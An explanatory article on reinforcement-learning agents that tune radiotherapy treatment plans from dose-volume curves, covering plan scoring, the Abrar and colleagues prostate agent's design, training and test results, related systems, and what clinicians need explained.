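# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents that plan radiotherapy from dose-volume data

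## What do dose-volume constraints decide in a radiotherapy plan?

Radiotherapy treatment planning determines how a machine will deliver radiation to a patient's tumour and how much the healthy organs nearby will absorb. A human planner does this with a treatment planning system (TPS), software that computes a plan from the patient's anatomy and a set of dose goals. Researchers have also trained programs, called planning agents, to do the planner's job. An agent receives figures on how much dose each organ gets, changes a setting in the TPS, and repeats this with the new figures until the plan is good enough or the allotted steps run out. It is much less clear why an agent makes one change rather than another. Abrar, Jia and Chi (2025), in *New insights into automatic treatment planning for cancer radiotherapy*, studied an agent for prostate cancer and believe their work is the first to apply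 explanation methods to automatic planning. That agent works from dose-volume figures, the same kind that clinicians largely use to judge plans.

### Inverse planning

Up to 60% of cancer patients receive radiotherapy, according to the American College of Radiology. High-energy radiation damages the DNA of cancer cells, but it also harms healthy cells along its path. In intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), a linear accelerator sends beams into the body from several angles, and the intensity of each beam varies across its width. The intensity is high where the beam is aimed at the tumour and low or zero where healthy tissue lies in the way. Together, the beams deliver a dose that follows the shape of the tumour, even if it is concave.

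A radiation oncologist (the physician in charge) first designates what to treat and what to avoid, as *Intensity-modulated radiation therapy* describes. The tumour region plus a safety margin forms the planning target volume (PTV), which should receive the prescribed dose. A healthy organ near the target whose dose must be limited is called an organ at risk (OAR). For prostate cancer, the main OARs are the bladder and the rectum. The rectum lies directly behind the prostate, so a dose that covers the target and its margin will nearly always reach the rectal wall too, although planners can shape how that dose is distributed.

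In forward planning, the older method, the planner chose the beams from experience, had the TPS add up their doses, and changed the beams if the result was unsatisfactory. IMRT has far too many settings to choose by hand. *Human-like intelligent automatic treatment planning of head and neck cancer radiation therapy* (Gao, Park and Jia, 2024) puts the number of machine parameters in a modern plan in the thousands. In inverse planning, the planner instead specifies the dose for the target and the tolerable dose for each organ, and the TPS calculates the beam intensities (*Intensity modulated radiotherapy*).

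The calculation is an optimisation. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Efficiency of Training a Virtual Treatment Planner Network*, give a compact version for prostate cancer. Their software treats the body as a grid of small volume elements, or voxels, and searches for the beam intensities that make a total penalty as small as possible. A rectum voxel adds to the penalty only if its dose exceeds a threshold, and then it adds

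½ × λ × (dose − threshold)²

where λ is the weight that the planner has given to the rectum. Suppose a voxel receives 60 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose). With the threshold at 48 Gy the excess is 12 Gy and the voxel adds 72λ. If the planner lowers the threshold to 40 Gy, the same voxel adds 200λ, and the optimiser has a much stronger incentive to take dose away from it. The bladder has a term of the same form, and the target has one term for too much dose and another for too little. Weights, dose thresholds and, in many systems, volume settings are the treatment planning parameters (TPPs): the controls through which a planner, or an agent, steers the optimiser.

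### The planner's loop, and who signs off

A planner rarely gets a good plan from the first set of parameters. According to *Interactive dose shaping part 1*, an optimisation weight has no direct clinical meaning, and nobody can assess its effect until the optimisation has finished. So the planner enters values, runs the optimiser, inspects the result on dose displays and dose-volume curves, revises the values by hand and repeats. This is still ordinary practice. For the manual plans in *Quantitative Evaluation of a Fully Automated Planning Solution*, planners derived their optimisation objectives from clinical goals and kept adjusting until the plan met clinical standards.

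Jafar and Jia (2026), in *Towards human-centric intelligent treatment planning for radiation therapy*, write that one plan takes hours to make, and that a complex case can take days or longer when reviewers send it back for changes. Plan quality depends heavily on the planner's experience and the time available.

In the workflow that Jafar and Jia describe, the physician, rather than the planner, is responsible for approving the plan. A medical physicist reviews its technical side, the physician judges whether it serves the clinical intent, and both send comments back to the planner. The physician remains responsible for approval in the AI-driven workflow that the same paper proposes, in which software operates the TPS and the physician sends comments directly to the software. The planning agents researchers have built so far take over the planner's exchange with the TPS, and a person still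 has to accept or refuse the resulting plan.

### Reading a dose-volume histogram

A finished plan assigns a dose to every voxel, which gives a reviewer too many numbers to read one by one. The dose-volume histogram (DVH) condenses them into one curve per organ. The curve shows what share of the organ receives at least the dose on the horizontal axis. It starts at 100%, since every part of an organ receives at least zero dose, and never rises. A good target curve stays near 100% up to the prescribed dose and then drops steeply, while a good curve for an organ at risk falls early.

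Clinicians specify single points on these curves with two notations. V is the volume that receives at least a given dose, so V60Gy is the share of the organ that receives 60 Gy or more. D is the dose that at least a given volume receives, so D95% is the dose that at least 95% of the structure receives. Shen and colleagues require D95% of the target to equal the prescription dose of 79.2 Gy. The volume can also be absolute. D0.03cc is the lowest dose within the hottest 0.03 cubic centimetres, a practical substitute for the maximum dose.

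If 36 of a rectum's 60 cubic centimetres receive at least 75.5% of the prescribed dose, its V75.5% is 60%. The same point on the dose-volume curve can be written as D60% = 75.5%. *Actor Critic with Experience Replay-based automatic treatment planning for prostate cancer* (Abrar, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) includes among its agent's criteria that rectum V75.5% must be below 55%, which is less than 33 cubic centimetres for this patient. The plan breaks that limit, so the planner has to bring a little over 3 cubic centimetres of rectum below the 75.5% dose. Any part of the rectum now above that dose would count equally, because a dose-volume histogram (DVH) does not record where in the organ the dose falls.

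### Three things called a constraint

Radiotherapy papers use the word "constraint" for a limit by which clinicians judge a plan, a control inside the optimiser, and an item in a scoring formula. The three are easy to confuse because their numbers often look alike, but the rectum example gives a different result under each.

A clinical criterion determines whether the finished plan is acceptable, regardless of how the planner arrived at it. If the limit for the rectum is 55%, a plan at 60% fails and one at 54% passes. Some criteria also allow a range between passing and failing. In *Evaluation of a prostate SBRT planning workflow using auto‐segmentation and knowledge‐based planning*, the rectum volume above 36 Gy should be no more than 1 cubic centimetre, but anything under 3 is an acceptable variation. Of the 20 reference plans in that study, 12 met the limit and 8 were acceptable variations.

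The setting inside the optimiser is a TPP. Gao and colleagues call these settings "dosimetric constraints", and each of theirs consists of a dose, a weight and, where it applies, a volume. Most of them are not strict limits, because the optimiser can exceed them at a penalty. A planner could enter the rectum limit in the TPS as at most 55% of the volume above 75.5% of the dose, and get back a plan with 60% of the volume above that dose, because the penalty for exceeding the rectum limit was smaller than the penalty for underdosing the target. In the system of Shen and colleagues, the rectum term has a weight and a dose threshold but no volume setting, so the planner could enter the 75.5% as the threshold but could not enter the 55% at all. Target coverage is the only dose requirement in their system that is a constraint in the mathematical sense, meaning that every plan the software returns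 must satisfy it.

For this reason, planners often enter values that deliberately differ from the criteria they hope to meet. In *Quantitative comparison of automatic and manual IMRT optimization for prostate cancer*, the target dose must not exceed 110% of the prescription, but the planners began with a maximum of 102% in the optimiser. How much stricter the entered values should be depends on the software. *Prostate stereotactic body radiotherapy with simultaneous integrated boost* reports that one version of the RapidArc system worked best with organ settings much lower than the actual limits, whereas on another system, Multiplan, overly strict settings could degrade the plan. A reader who finds "rectum, 40 Gy" among a plan's settings therefore can't infer that any clinician wanted the rectum below 40 Gy.

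The third kind of constraint belongs to the plan score, a number that summarizes how well a plan meets a list of criteria. An agent's designers need this number because a program can't learn from a physician's approval unless it is expressed numerically. In *Patient-Specific Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Replanning in Head-and-Neck Cancer Proton Therapy* (2025), for example, the software checks the dose against "clinical constraints" to compute the score and the reward. A score criterion is usually based on a clinical one, but it has to give partial credit, and the designers decide how. Shen and colleagues give a plan 1 point if the rectum's V60Gy is below 50%, nothing if it is above 55%, and a proportional share in between. Since 60 Gy is close to 75.5% of their prescribed dose, their scale fits the example well enough to show the difference.

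| Rectum volume above the dose | Share of the 60 cm³ rectum | Clinical limit of 55% | Points in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.0 cm³ | 60% | broken | 0 |
| 33.6 cm³ | 56% | broken | 0 |
| 32.4 cm³ | 54% | met | 0.2 |
| 31.5 cm³ | 52.5% | met | 0.5 |
| 29.4 cm³ | 49% | met | 1 |

A plan at 54% meets the clinician's limit and scores a fifth of a point. An agent that maximises this score will keep lowering the rectum dose after the limit is met, until it reaches 50%, below which this criterion adds nothing more. The score is also flat above 55%, so going from 60% to 56% adds nothing to the score, even though it is a real improvement for the patient.

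### How a plan can pass and still be poor

Limits of this sort are set for patients in general. A plan that gives the specified dose to 54% of the rectum passes both for a patient whose anatomy makes 54% hard to achieve and for one whose anatomy would have allowed 35%. Moore, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) measured this shortfall in *Quantifying Unnecessary Normal Tissue Complication Risks due to Suboptimal Planning*. For 219 IMRT patients in the 79.2 Gy arm of a prostate trial, RTOG 0126, they predicted the organ DVHs that each plan could have achieved, then used a model of rectal complications to estimate the difference in risk. They concluded that deficient planning had exposed patients to substantial excess risk. Jafar and Jia report the study's figure as 9.1% of patients having a complication risk that was needlessly 10% higher, and add that clinics frequently accept suboptimal plans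 without knowing it.

The excess risk is a model's estimate, and the observed harm is less certain. Rectal toxicities occurred in 6 of 73 patients with high-quality plans and 10 of 73 with low-quality plans. That difference could easily be due to chance (P = .21), and Moore and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the limited statistical power of a retrospective study.

A criterion can also be too coarse to prevent what it is meant to prevent. One trial protocol for throat cancer allowed up to 1% of the tissue outside the targets to receive more than 72.6 Gy, but the volume of that tissue is so large that even 1% can be a substantial amount. *Planning quality and delivery efficiency of sMLC delivered IMRT treatment* describes a plan that met this limit and all the other dosimetric criteria with 43 cubic centimetres of healthy tissue above that dose, and says the plan may be clinically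 unacceptable.

A planning agent may also neglect whatever the list of constraints leaves out. Gao and colleagues compared their head-and-neck agent's plans with the plans patients had received, using a score with a maximum of 150. In one case the agent's plan scored 130.86 and the human one 108.29, and the agent's plan spared the healthy organs better. It also had larger hot spots, small regions of excess dose, in two of the lower-dose targets. The score had no criterion for evenness of dose in those two targets, so the agent had never learned to provide it, whereas the human planner had followed the clinic's guidelines and kept the dose even. The researchers concede that the hot spots may not be clinically acceptable. This seems to me the most instructive of the cases for planning agents, because the higher score and the defect had the same cause.

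Even a complete list of dose-volume criteria would not determine which plan is chosen, because physicians weigh organs differently. Jafar and Jia note that a physician can reject a plan that meets the standard guidelines because of individual preference. The criteria determine which plans are worth a physician's attention, but much of the choice among those plans depends on other factors.

### The planner's loop in the terms of reinforcement learning

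Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, rewarding or penalising the outcome, and adjusting the program to make actions with good outcomes more likely. Its basic terms fit the planner's loop fairly well.

The state is the information available when a decision is due. A human planner has the DVHs, the dose displays and a memory of similar patients. An agent has the inputs its designers give it, which are the DVH for Shen and colleagues' agent and a list of 21 criterion scores for Gao and colleagues'. An action is one adjustment, such as lowering the rectum's dose threshold. The TPS then optimises again, and the new plan gives the next state. The reward is a number attached to that step. For all of the agents above whose designers specify it, the reward is the new plan score minus the old one. If the rectum's figure in the example falls from 60% to 54% and nothing else changes,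 the reward is 0.2. If the same adjustment also gives the target too much dose and lowers the score there by 0.3 points, the reward is −0.1.

A policy is the rule that leads from a state to an action. An experienced planner has one, such as "the rectum is over its limit and the target has room, so tighten the rectum", though few planners could write all of it down. An agent's policy is explicit in the sense that a computer can evaluate it. The policy of the prostate agent built by Abrar, Sapkota and colleagues assigns a probability to each possible adjustment, given the current curves.

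The reward covers a single step, and good planning often takes several. Hence the action value, usually written Q, which is the total reward to expect from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards:

Q = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ for the next, and so on, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose a first adjustment brings the rectum from 60% to 56% and a second brings it from 56% to 52.5%. Nothing else changes, and there are no further gains. The first adjustment has a reward of 0 and the second has a reward of 0.5. With γ at 0.99, the first adjustment has an action value of 0 + 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.495, even though its immediate reward is 0. An experienced planner would make the first adjustment without hesitation, but an agent has to learn from repeated trials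 that it is worth making.

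## How does an agent tune a plan from its dose-volume curves?

Abrar and colleagues' prostate agent follows the planner's loop, changing one setting at a time. After each optimisation, a small neural network receives the dose-volume curves for the target, bladder and rectum and assigns a probability to each of 18 possible adjustments. The program then samples one adjustment from these probabilities, so two runs on the same patient can make different adjustments and produce different plans.

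### What the optimiser minimises

The research group wrote its own TPS, following the documentation of Eclipse, a commercial system made by Varian. For a given set of TPPs, this TPS searches for the beam intensities x that minimise

½‖Mx − dₚ‖²₋ + ½λ‖(Mx − t dₚ)ᵥ‖²₊ + Σᵢ ½λᵢ‖(Mᵢx − tᵢdₚ)ᵥᵢ‖²₊

under two conditions: no intensity may be negative, and D95% of the target must equal the prescription dose dₚ.

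Each beam consists of many narrow beamlets, and x lists their intensities. The matrix M holds the dose that each beamlet deposits in each target voxel at unit intensity, so Mx gives the dose to each target voxel. Mᵢ holds the same information for organ i, which is either the bladder or the rectum. The squared double bars mean a sum of squared differences over voxels. A small minus sign restricts the sum to voxels that receive too little dose, and a small plus sign to those that receive too much.

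The first term penalises underdose in the target. It has no adjustable weight, so the other weights are relative to it. The second term penalises target voxels that receive more than t times the prescription. The last term does the same for the bladder and the rectum, each with its own weight and threshold. A term's V limits the penalty to the hottest fraction of the structure. With V at 0.1, for example, only the hottest tenth of the target can add a penalty for overdose.

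The condition on D95% strongly affects how the settings behave because no choice of TPPs can relax it. If the optimiser turns down the beamlets that cross the rectum, other beamlets have to make up the target dose, and parts of the target may then receive too much. The agent mostly trades organ dose against these hot spots in the target.

### Nine settings, eighteen adjustments

Each of three structures has a weight, a dose threshold and a volume setting, for a total of nine TPPs. The agent can raise or lower each TPP by a fixed factor, so it has 18 possible actions.

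| Setting | Increase | Decrease | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, any structure | × 1.65 | × 0.6 | none |
| Dose threshold, target | × 1.01 | × 0.91 | 1 to 1.2 times the prescription |
| Dose threshold, bladder or rectum | × 1.25 | × 0.6 | at most the prescription |
| Volume setting, target | × 1.25 | × 0.8 | at most 0.3 |
| Volume setting, bladder or rectum | × 1.25 | × 0.8 | at most 1 |

Abrar and colleagues chose these factors from experience and do not expect them to have much effect on whether planning converges. But the factors affect how easily the agent can undo a mistake. If the agent raises a weight and then lowers it, the weight returns to 99% of its old value. An organ's dose threshold falls from 1 to 0.6 in one step but takes three steps to return, passing through 0.75 and 0.94.

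Some adjustments can also have no effect. In one group of tests, every setting started at 1 except the target's volume setting, which started at 0.1. From there, 5 of the 18 actions change nothing because the setting they adjust is already at its limit. For example, the bladder's threshold cannot rise above the prescription dose. An agent that draws one of these actions uses a step to optimise the same problem again.

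The network has no action that leaves the plan unchanged, so it cannot end the process. The surrounding software does that by checking the score. But *Automated Treatment Planning for Interstitial HDR Brachytherapy for Locally Advanced Cervical Cancer* (Moradi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for cervical brachytherapy (treatment with a radioactive source inside the body) that does have such an action. One of its 17 actions leaves every setting unchanged, and an episode can end when the agent keeps choosing it.

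### What the network receives, and what it does not

The program reads 100 points from each of the three curves and feeds the resulting 300 numbers to the network. They pass through a first layer of 32 units and then a memory layer of the same size. The network then splits into two outputs, or heads, one for the policy, which is a probability for each of the 18 actions, and one for the value of each action. The network has about 20,000 learnable parameters, and roughly half of them connect the 300 inputs to the first layer.

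The agent receives no image of the patient or map of the dose. Two patients with identical curves give it the same input at the first step, even if the rectum of one lies much closer to the target. Abrar and colleagues explain in their attribution study that the network also has no access to the current TPPs or the detailed evaluation of the plan. Its input therefore doesn't show that the rectum's threshold has reached its limit, or that the plan has just failed a particular rectum criterion. The criteria influence the agent only through the reward during training. If the trained agent responds to the part of the rectum curve where a criterion applies, it must have learned that this part matters.

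Because the agent does not see the settings, two plans can have the same curves even though the rectum's weight is already very high in one and low in the other. The best next adjustment may well differ, but the agent cannot tell the plans apart from the curves alone. Specialists call this a partially observed decision process. The researchers included the memory layer, a long short-term memory (LSTM) cell, to address this problem and stabilise training.

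The cell carries two lists of 32 numbers from one planning step to the next, the cell state c and the hidden state h. It updates them as follows:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication item by item. The gates f, i and o are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, and g is a list of candidate new values. The cell computes all four from its current input, which comes from the dose-volume curves, and from the previous hidden state. The forget gate f sets how much of each old value is kept, the input gate i sets how much of each new value is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the result is passed to the two heads. If f stays at 0.9 for an item and nothing new is added, 59% of the old value remains after five steps.

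The policy at each step depends on the 300 dose-volume values and 64 values that the cell has carried over, so the same curves can lead to different action probabilities at step 2 and step 12. The program does not feed its chosen actions back into the network, so the memory can reflect an earlier adjustment only through the change that adjustment made to the curves.

Reinforcement learning does not require any of these omissions. Moradi and colleagues include the current TPP values in their agent's input so that it can learn how a setting relates to the resulting dose. In *Automatic Treatment Planning using Reinforcement Learning for High-dose-rate Prostate Brachytherapy*, Wang, Feng and Yang (2025) give their agent three-dimensional maps of the anatomy and the dose, along with a few dose-volume figures. Their agent needs the anatomy because it decides where the needles should go. The short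 input that Abrar and colleagues use keeps the network small, and all of its information about the current plan consists of points on curves that clinicians already know how to read.

### Nine criteria and the reward

The plan score comes from ProKnow, a commercial scoring system, and uses nine of its criteria for prostate IMRT.

| Structure | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Bladder | V81.2% below 55%, V88.1% below 40%, V94.3% below 30%, V100.6% below 20% |
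| Rectum | V75.5% below 55%, V81.2% below 40%, V88.1% below 30%, V94.3% below 20% |
| Target | D0.03cc below 109.6% of the prescription |

Most of the odd percentages correspond to round doses. A follow-up paper, *A Machine-to-Machine Knowledge-Guided LLM Agent for Generalizable Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (Abrar, Jia and Chi, 2026), gives the prescription as 79.5 Gy, so V75.5% is the volume above 60 Gy and V94.3% is the volume above 75 Gy. Each criterion is worth one point, for a maximum score of 9. The researchers adjusted the criteria slightly for scoring, and scores such as 8.9 indicate that a plan can earn part of a point.

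Only one of the nine criteria concerns the target, and it limits the hot spot. No criterion measures target coverage, because the optimiser enforces it. The criteria also omit the femoral heads, the tops of the thigh bones on either side of the prostate, so a score of 9 from the original agent does not reflect the dose they receive. The 2026 paper adds them as organs at risk in a harder version of the task, where the maximum score is 15.

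The reward for each step is again the change in the plan score. Over a whole run the intermediate scores cancel and the rewards add up to the final score minus the initial score, so an agent gains nothing by making a plan worse and then repairing it. The discount factor of 0.99 slightly favors earlier gains, so a point gained at the sixteenth step counts 0.86 times as much as one gained at the first.

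### One plan, from score 2 to score 9

Abrar and colleagues illustrate the process with a representative test case. The initial plan, which scores 2, fails to spare the bladder, partly fails to spare the rectum and has a hot spot in the target.

1. The agent lowers the bladder's dose threshold. The bladder now meets all its criteria, and the score rises to 4.
2. It lowers the rectum's threshold. This spares more of the rectum but makes the target hotter still.
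3. Over the next 14 steps it lowers the weights of the rectum and the bladder, lowers the target's own overdose threshold and raises the target's weight. The score reaches 9 at step 16.

The first step works like the lowered rectum threshold in the earlier example, but more abruptly. A bladder voxel at 90% of the prescription adds no penalty while the threshold is at 100%, but one decrease moves the threshold to 60%, which puts the voxel 24 Gy above it.

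Because target coverage is fixed, the dose removed from the rectum in step 2 has to reach the target from other directions, and the long third stage consists largely of repairing the resulting hot spot. An organ's threshold determines which voxels count as overdosed, and its weight determines how heavily the optimiser counts that overdose against its other objectives. Lowering the threshold and then the weight therefore keeps a strict limit on the organ but gives it less priority.

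Abrar and colleagues say these adjustments mirror what a human dosimetrist would do. That is plausible, but it is their own interpretation of the sequence. They did not have a dosimetrist plan the same patient from the same starting point.

### Training on a single patient

The agent learned by actor-critic with experience replay (ACER). The policy head is the actor and the action-value head is the critic. The critic's estimates also give an average value for the present plan:

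V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a. Training then changes the network's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(a|s) × [Qʳᵉᵗ(s, a) − V(s)]

Here Qʳᵉᵗ is an estimate of the action's value that combines the rewards that followed with the critic's predictions. The gradient points towards making the action more probable, and training moves the policy in that direction if the bracket is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Suppose the policy gives equal probability to lowering and raising the rectum's threshold. If lowering it has an expected reward of 2.0 points and raising it 0.4, the average is 1.2. Lowering the threshold is 0.8 better than average, so training makes that action more probable and raising the threshold less probable. A small extra term rewards the policy for spreading probability over several actions, so that it does not settle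 on a mediocre routine too early.

The program uses experience replay, which means it stores up to 100,000 past steps and learns from them again. Each optimisation takes time, so reusing steps saves a lot of it. But old steps reflect an old policy, so the method weights each stored action by its present probability divided by its probability when the program recorded it. An action whose probability rose from 0.02 to 0.4 would have a weight of 20, which the method cuts to 10 so that no single action dominates. A separate correction accounts for the bias this cut introduces.

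All the training plans came from one patient. The program could generate as many initial plans as it needed by starting from random TPP values. Each attempt lasted at most 20 steps, and training ran for about 250,000 steps, which took 7 days on an ordinary desktop processor. The average score on two other patients, used for validation, climbed towards 9 until about step 200,000 and then fluctuated widely, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to the training patient. They tested the agent from step 120,500.

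A single patient can provide varied training data for this network because it receives only dose-volume curves, and random settings produce a wide range of curves even for one anatomy. One patient would almost certainly be too few for a network that received images. The network still cannot learn from one patient how differently other patients' curves respond to the same adjustment, so this had to be examined in the tests.

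### How well the agent did on other patients

Abrar and colleagues tested the agent on three datasets. The first is the group's collection, which also supplied the training patient. The other two are public: CORT, with one prostate patient, and TROTS, with 30.

| Test | Patients | Initial plans | Mean score before | Mean score after | Plans at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own dataset, standard start | 49 | 49 | 6.20 | 8.85 | 42 |
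| Own dataset, random starts | the same 49 | 147 | 6.33 | 8.92 | 135 |
| CORT, random starts | 1 | 30 | 3.91 | 9.00 | 30 |
| TROTS, random starts | 30 | 90 | 7.98 | 8.96 | 86 |

The researchers report that, across all tests, the mean score rose from 6.20 to 8.93 and 93.09% of cases reached the maximum of 9. No plan finished below 7. Combining the separate results gives slightly different figures, with 293 of 316 plans (92.7%) at the maximum and a mean initial score of about 6.55, but the differences are too small to change the overall conclusion.

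More importantly, the 316 plans come from 80 patients. The perfect result on CORT comes from 30 attempts at the same anatomy, and the TROTS plans started so close to 8 that the agent could gain only about one point. The first row, with one run per patient from a standard start, is probably closest to how a clinic would use such a tool. There the agent reached the maximum score for 86% of patients, which is still a strong result for a network trained on a single anatomy. The TROTS results suggest that this performance does not depend on one hospital's data.

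The training run also produced a better agent than the published one. For their attribution study, Abrar and colleagues took six versions saved between steps 100,000 and 200,000 and ran each version five times on each of 39 patients whose initial plans scored below the maximum of 9. The version from step 120,500 reached the maximum in 176 of 195 runs, taking 18 steps on average. The version from step 160,000 reached it in 191 runs, taking about 14 steps. Validation on two patients had not been enough to identify the best version.

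*The development of a deep reinforcement learning network for dose-volume-constrained treatment planning* (Sprouts, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes the group's previous prostate agent. This agent used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates only action values and takes the action with the highest one. On 50 patients from the same collection, it raised the mean score from 6.18 to 8.14, while the newer agent reached 8.85 on 49 patients. The older agent's final scores also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 1.27 against 0.43, and some very poor initial plans hardly improved.

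Abrar and colleagues also compared how the two agents rank actions, using five patients whose initial plans failed all four rectum criteria. The new agent gave by far the highest probability to lowering the rectum's dose threshold, and probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller to harmful actions such as raising it. The DQN agent gave different actions similar values, and its top two actions had opposite effects on the rectum.

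The DQN's contradictory ranking is a more serious finding than the closeness of its action values. Action values, unlike probabilities, tend to be similar even for a good planner, because each includes everything the agent can still gain afterwards, and a poor first step loses little if later steps can correct it. In a further test, small changes to the curves altered the new agent's leading action less often than the DQN's. Abrar and colleagues suggest several reasons for the improvement, including the random policy and the more stable training method, but they have not tested these separately.

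### From brachytherapy to head-and-neck cancer

This line of work began with *Intelligent Inverse Treatment Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2018), which describes an agent for a simpler problem, planning cervical brachytherapy. In this treatment, a radioactive source moves through an applicator and stops at set positions. The agent took the dose-volume curves as input and adjusted only the weights of four organs. On five test patients, it lowered a weighted sum of organ doses by 10.7% compared with human planners' clinical plans.

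That comparison favoured the agent, because it had been trained to optimise this sum, while the human planners had aimed for a clinically acceptable plan. Shen and colleagues warn readers not to mistake their reward for one used in a real clinical situation. They also showed that changing the reward directly affects the plan. Their first reward gave the bladder a fifth as much weight as the other organs. When they retrained the agent with equal weights, the bladder dose of one test patient fell from 1.18 to 0.97 Gy, and the rectum dose rose from 1.35 to 1.70 Gy. They called their agent a black box and wrote that deciphering it would be essential for safe clinical use.

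The same group then moved to external-beam radiotherapy for prostate cancer. Some variants of their agent used planners' rules to speed up training, and others split each decision into levels. Sprouts and colleagues built an agent that adjusted the kinds of settings Eclipse uses. They trained it on their own treatment planning system, then connected it to Eclipse for two patients, whose plan scores rose from 8 to 8.4 and 8.7.

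Gao, Shen and colleagues (2023) centred their work on Eclipse in *Implementation and evaluation of an intelligent automatic treatment planning robot*. Their agent planned prostate stereotactic body radiotherapy, which delivers a few large doses instead of many small ones. It would have come third in a 2016 planning competition, with 142.1 of 150 points against a median of 134.6. They also compared its plans with human plans for 36 patients treated at their hospital. For the 20 patients with IMRT, the agent averaged 110.6 points and the human planners 110.4. For the 16 with volumetric modulated arc therapy (VMAT), in which the machine rotates around the patient while it irradiates, the averages were 126.2 and 125.4. Experienced physicists reviewed the workflow, plan quality and planning time and found them satisfactory.

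Head-and-neck cancer has several targets with different prescriptions, packed between sensitive organs. Gao and colleagues found that training on an in-house TPS no longer worked well enough for these cases, because its doses differed slightly from those of Eclipse. They trained the agent in Eclipse instead, again on one patient, and entered it in a 2023 planning challenge. It came first in the phase for planning efficiency, with a plan that took 15 minutes and met all the quality requirements. On 20 clinical patients it averaged 125.33 points, against 117.76 for the clinic's plans. However, dosimetrists designed the auxiliary structures that help shape the dose, and the agent adjusted only eight parameters while most others stayed fixed.

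In proton therapy, a change in the patient's anatomy during treatment can shift the depth at which protons deposit most of their dose. *Patient-Specific Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Replanning in Head-and-Neck Cancer Proton Therapy* describes agents trained separately for each of eight patients, on the original scan and on simulated changes to it. The researchers then tested the agents on the later scans for which these patients had needed a new plan. The better of two training methods averaged 141.50 points out of 150, and a human planner reached 136.32.

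*A tandem reinforcement learning framework for localized prostate cancer treatment planning* (2026) extends the approach to the parameters of the treatment machine, which the prostate agent and others like it leave to the optimiser. Yang (2026), in *Developing Intelligent Reinforcement Learning Bots for Radiation Therapy Treatment Planning*, describes a system that forecasts how the dose will respond to an adjustment before choosing it, so that clinical priorities can change without retraining. The prostate agent would need retraining because its reward contains nine specific criteria and its network accepts exactly three curves. A fourth structure would add 100 inputs and six actions, and training would have to start again. Abrar and colleagues cite this rigidity as a reason for passing the agent's final settings to a language model instead.

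### How close to the clinic?

Of these systems, the Eclipse agent for prostate cancer seems the closest to routine use. It operates software that clinics already have, and its plans scored about as well as human plans for the same patients. But evaluations in this line of work compare plan scores, mostly for patients a hospital had already treated with a human plan. They do not follow patients treated with an agent's plan, and they rarely include more than a few dozen people.

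The prostate agent of Abrar and colleagues is further from clinical use. They tested it only on their own TPS. They argue that it should also work on a commercial TPS because the agent of Sprouts and colleagues did, but that agent was tested on a commercial TPS with only two patients, and the head-and-neck work shows that small dose differences between systems can matter. In May 2026 the group was still using its in-house TPS and described its newest system as a prototype.

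Clinics also use other forms of automated planning that are easily confused with these agents. Knowledge-based planning uses earlier patients' plans to predict the dose achievable for each organ. Multi-criteria optimisation computes a set of plans with different compromises and lets the planner choose among them. Neither uses an agent that learns by trial and error, and according to Abrar and colleagues, both still require a human expert to turn the predicted or chosen doses into settings. A hospital's statement that it plans automatically is therefore not evidence that it uses reinforcement learning.

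Even these more established tools have spread slowly. Abrar and colleagues cite a 2021 review that found commercial products hard to learn, inflexible about dose preferences and, where they used AI, dependent on large datasets. *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning*, a review published in May 2026, still lists generalisability, interpretability and safety among the problems that limit widespread adoption of AI planning.

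Based on the published studies, reinforcement-learning planners are research systems as of 2026. However, a hospital could already be using an agent it developed itself without having reported it.

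## What do clinicians and regulators need an explanation for?

If a hospital adopted a planning agent, the planner would want to know which trade-off to change, the medical physicist whether the system is failing, and the physician whether the trade-off suits the patient. A regulator would want to know whether the device behaves as its manufacturer claims. Knowing why the agent lowered the rectum's dose threshold at step 2 would not answer any of these questions on its own.

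*Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification, treatment response*, a review of AI in colorectal cancer, recommends that studies of explanations specify in advance who the user is and what they have to decide. This advice also suits radiotherapy planning, where an explanation can concern one tuning step, one finished plan or the whole system.

### Who asks, and about what

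Suppose the prostate agent finishes with 54% of the rectum above 75.5% of the prescribed dose, and the physician asks for 45%. The planner has to find a setting that would achieve this and see what gets worse elsewhere, for instance whether the target develops hot spots. Both are questions about the finished plan. Attribution might show that the agent lowered the rectum's threshold mainly in response to the high-dose part of the rectum curve, but the planner would still have to run the optimiser to learn what a further reduction would make worse. Explaining a single step like this is more useful if the planner takes over halfway, or if the agent keeps making an adjustment that looks wrong.

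Planners already correct plans made by automated tools that don't use reinforcement learning. *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool for prostate only* describes a pilot at three community sites, where the tool produced plans by multi-criteria optimisation. Dosimetrists, the specialists who do most of the planning in many US clinics, spent a median of 10 more minutes improving each plan. Their most frequent comment was that they had to shift hot spots, at 105% of the prescribed dose, from organs such as the bladder and rectum towards the target. Dosimetrists can see a hot spot on the dose display, so they can correct it without knowing how the tool produced it.

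Physicists mostly need an explanation of the whole system. In the same pilot, one prostate plan had to be redone because the patient had a hip prosthesis and needed partial arcs, whereas the tool always rotates the beam through two full arcs. Hip prostheses are now a known contraindication for the tool. Knowing that the tool only uses full arcs protects the next such patient, and finding this out required no analysis of dose-volume inputs. A physicist might want an explanation of individual steps when an agent fails on a patient for no visible reason. If the rectum was over its limit and the agent kept adjusting the bladder, it would help to know which dose-volume curve the agent was responding to.

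The physician has to judge the finished plan for a particular patient. Cardenas, Harms and Wang (2026), in *Parallel/Opposed*, give the example of a patient with interstitial lung disease, for whom a low lung dose may matter more than usual. If a planning system gave the lung its usual priority, the plan would be wrong for this patient even with a perfect explanation of that choice. The prostate agent could not account for such a condition, because it receives three curves and no medical history. The physician would need to see what the agent's plan trades away and, ideally, some alternatives.

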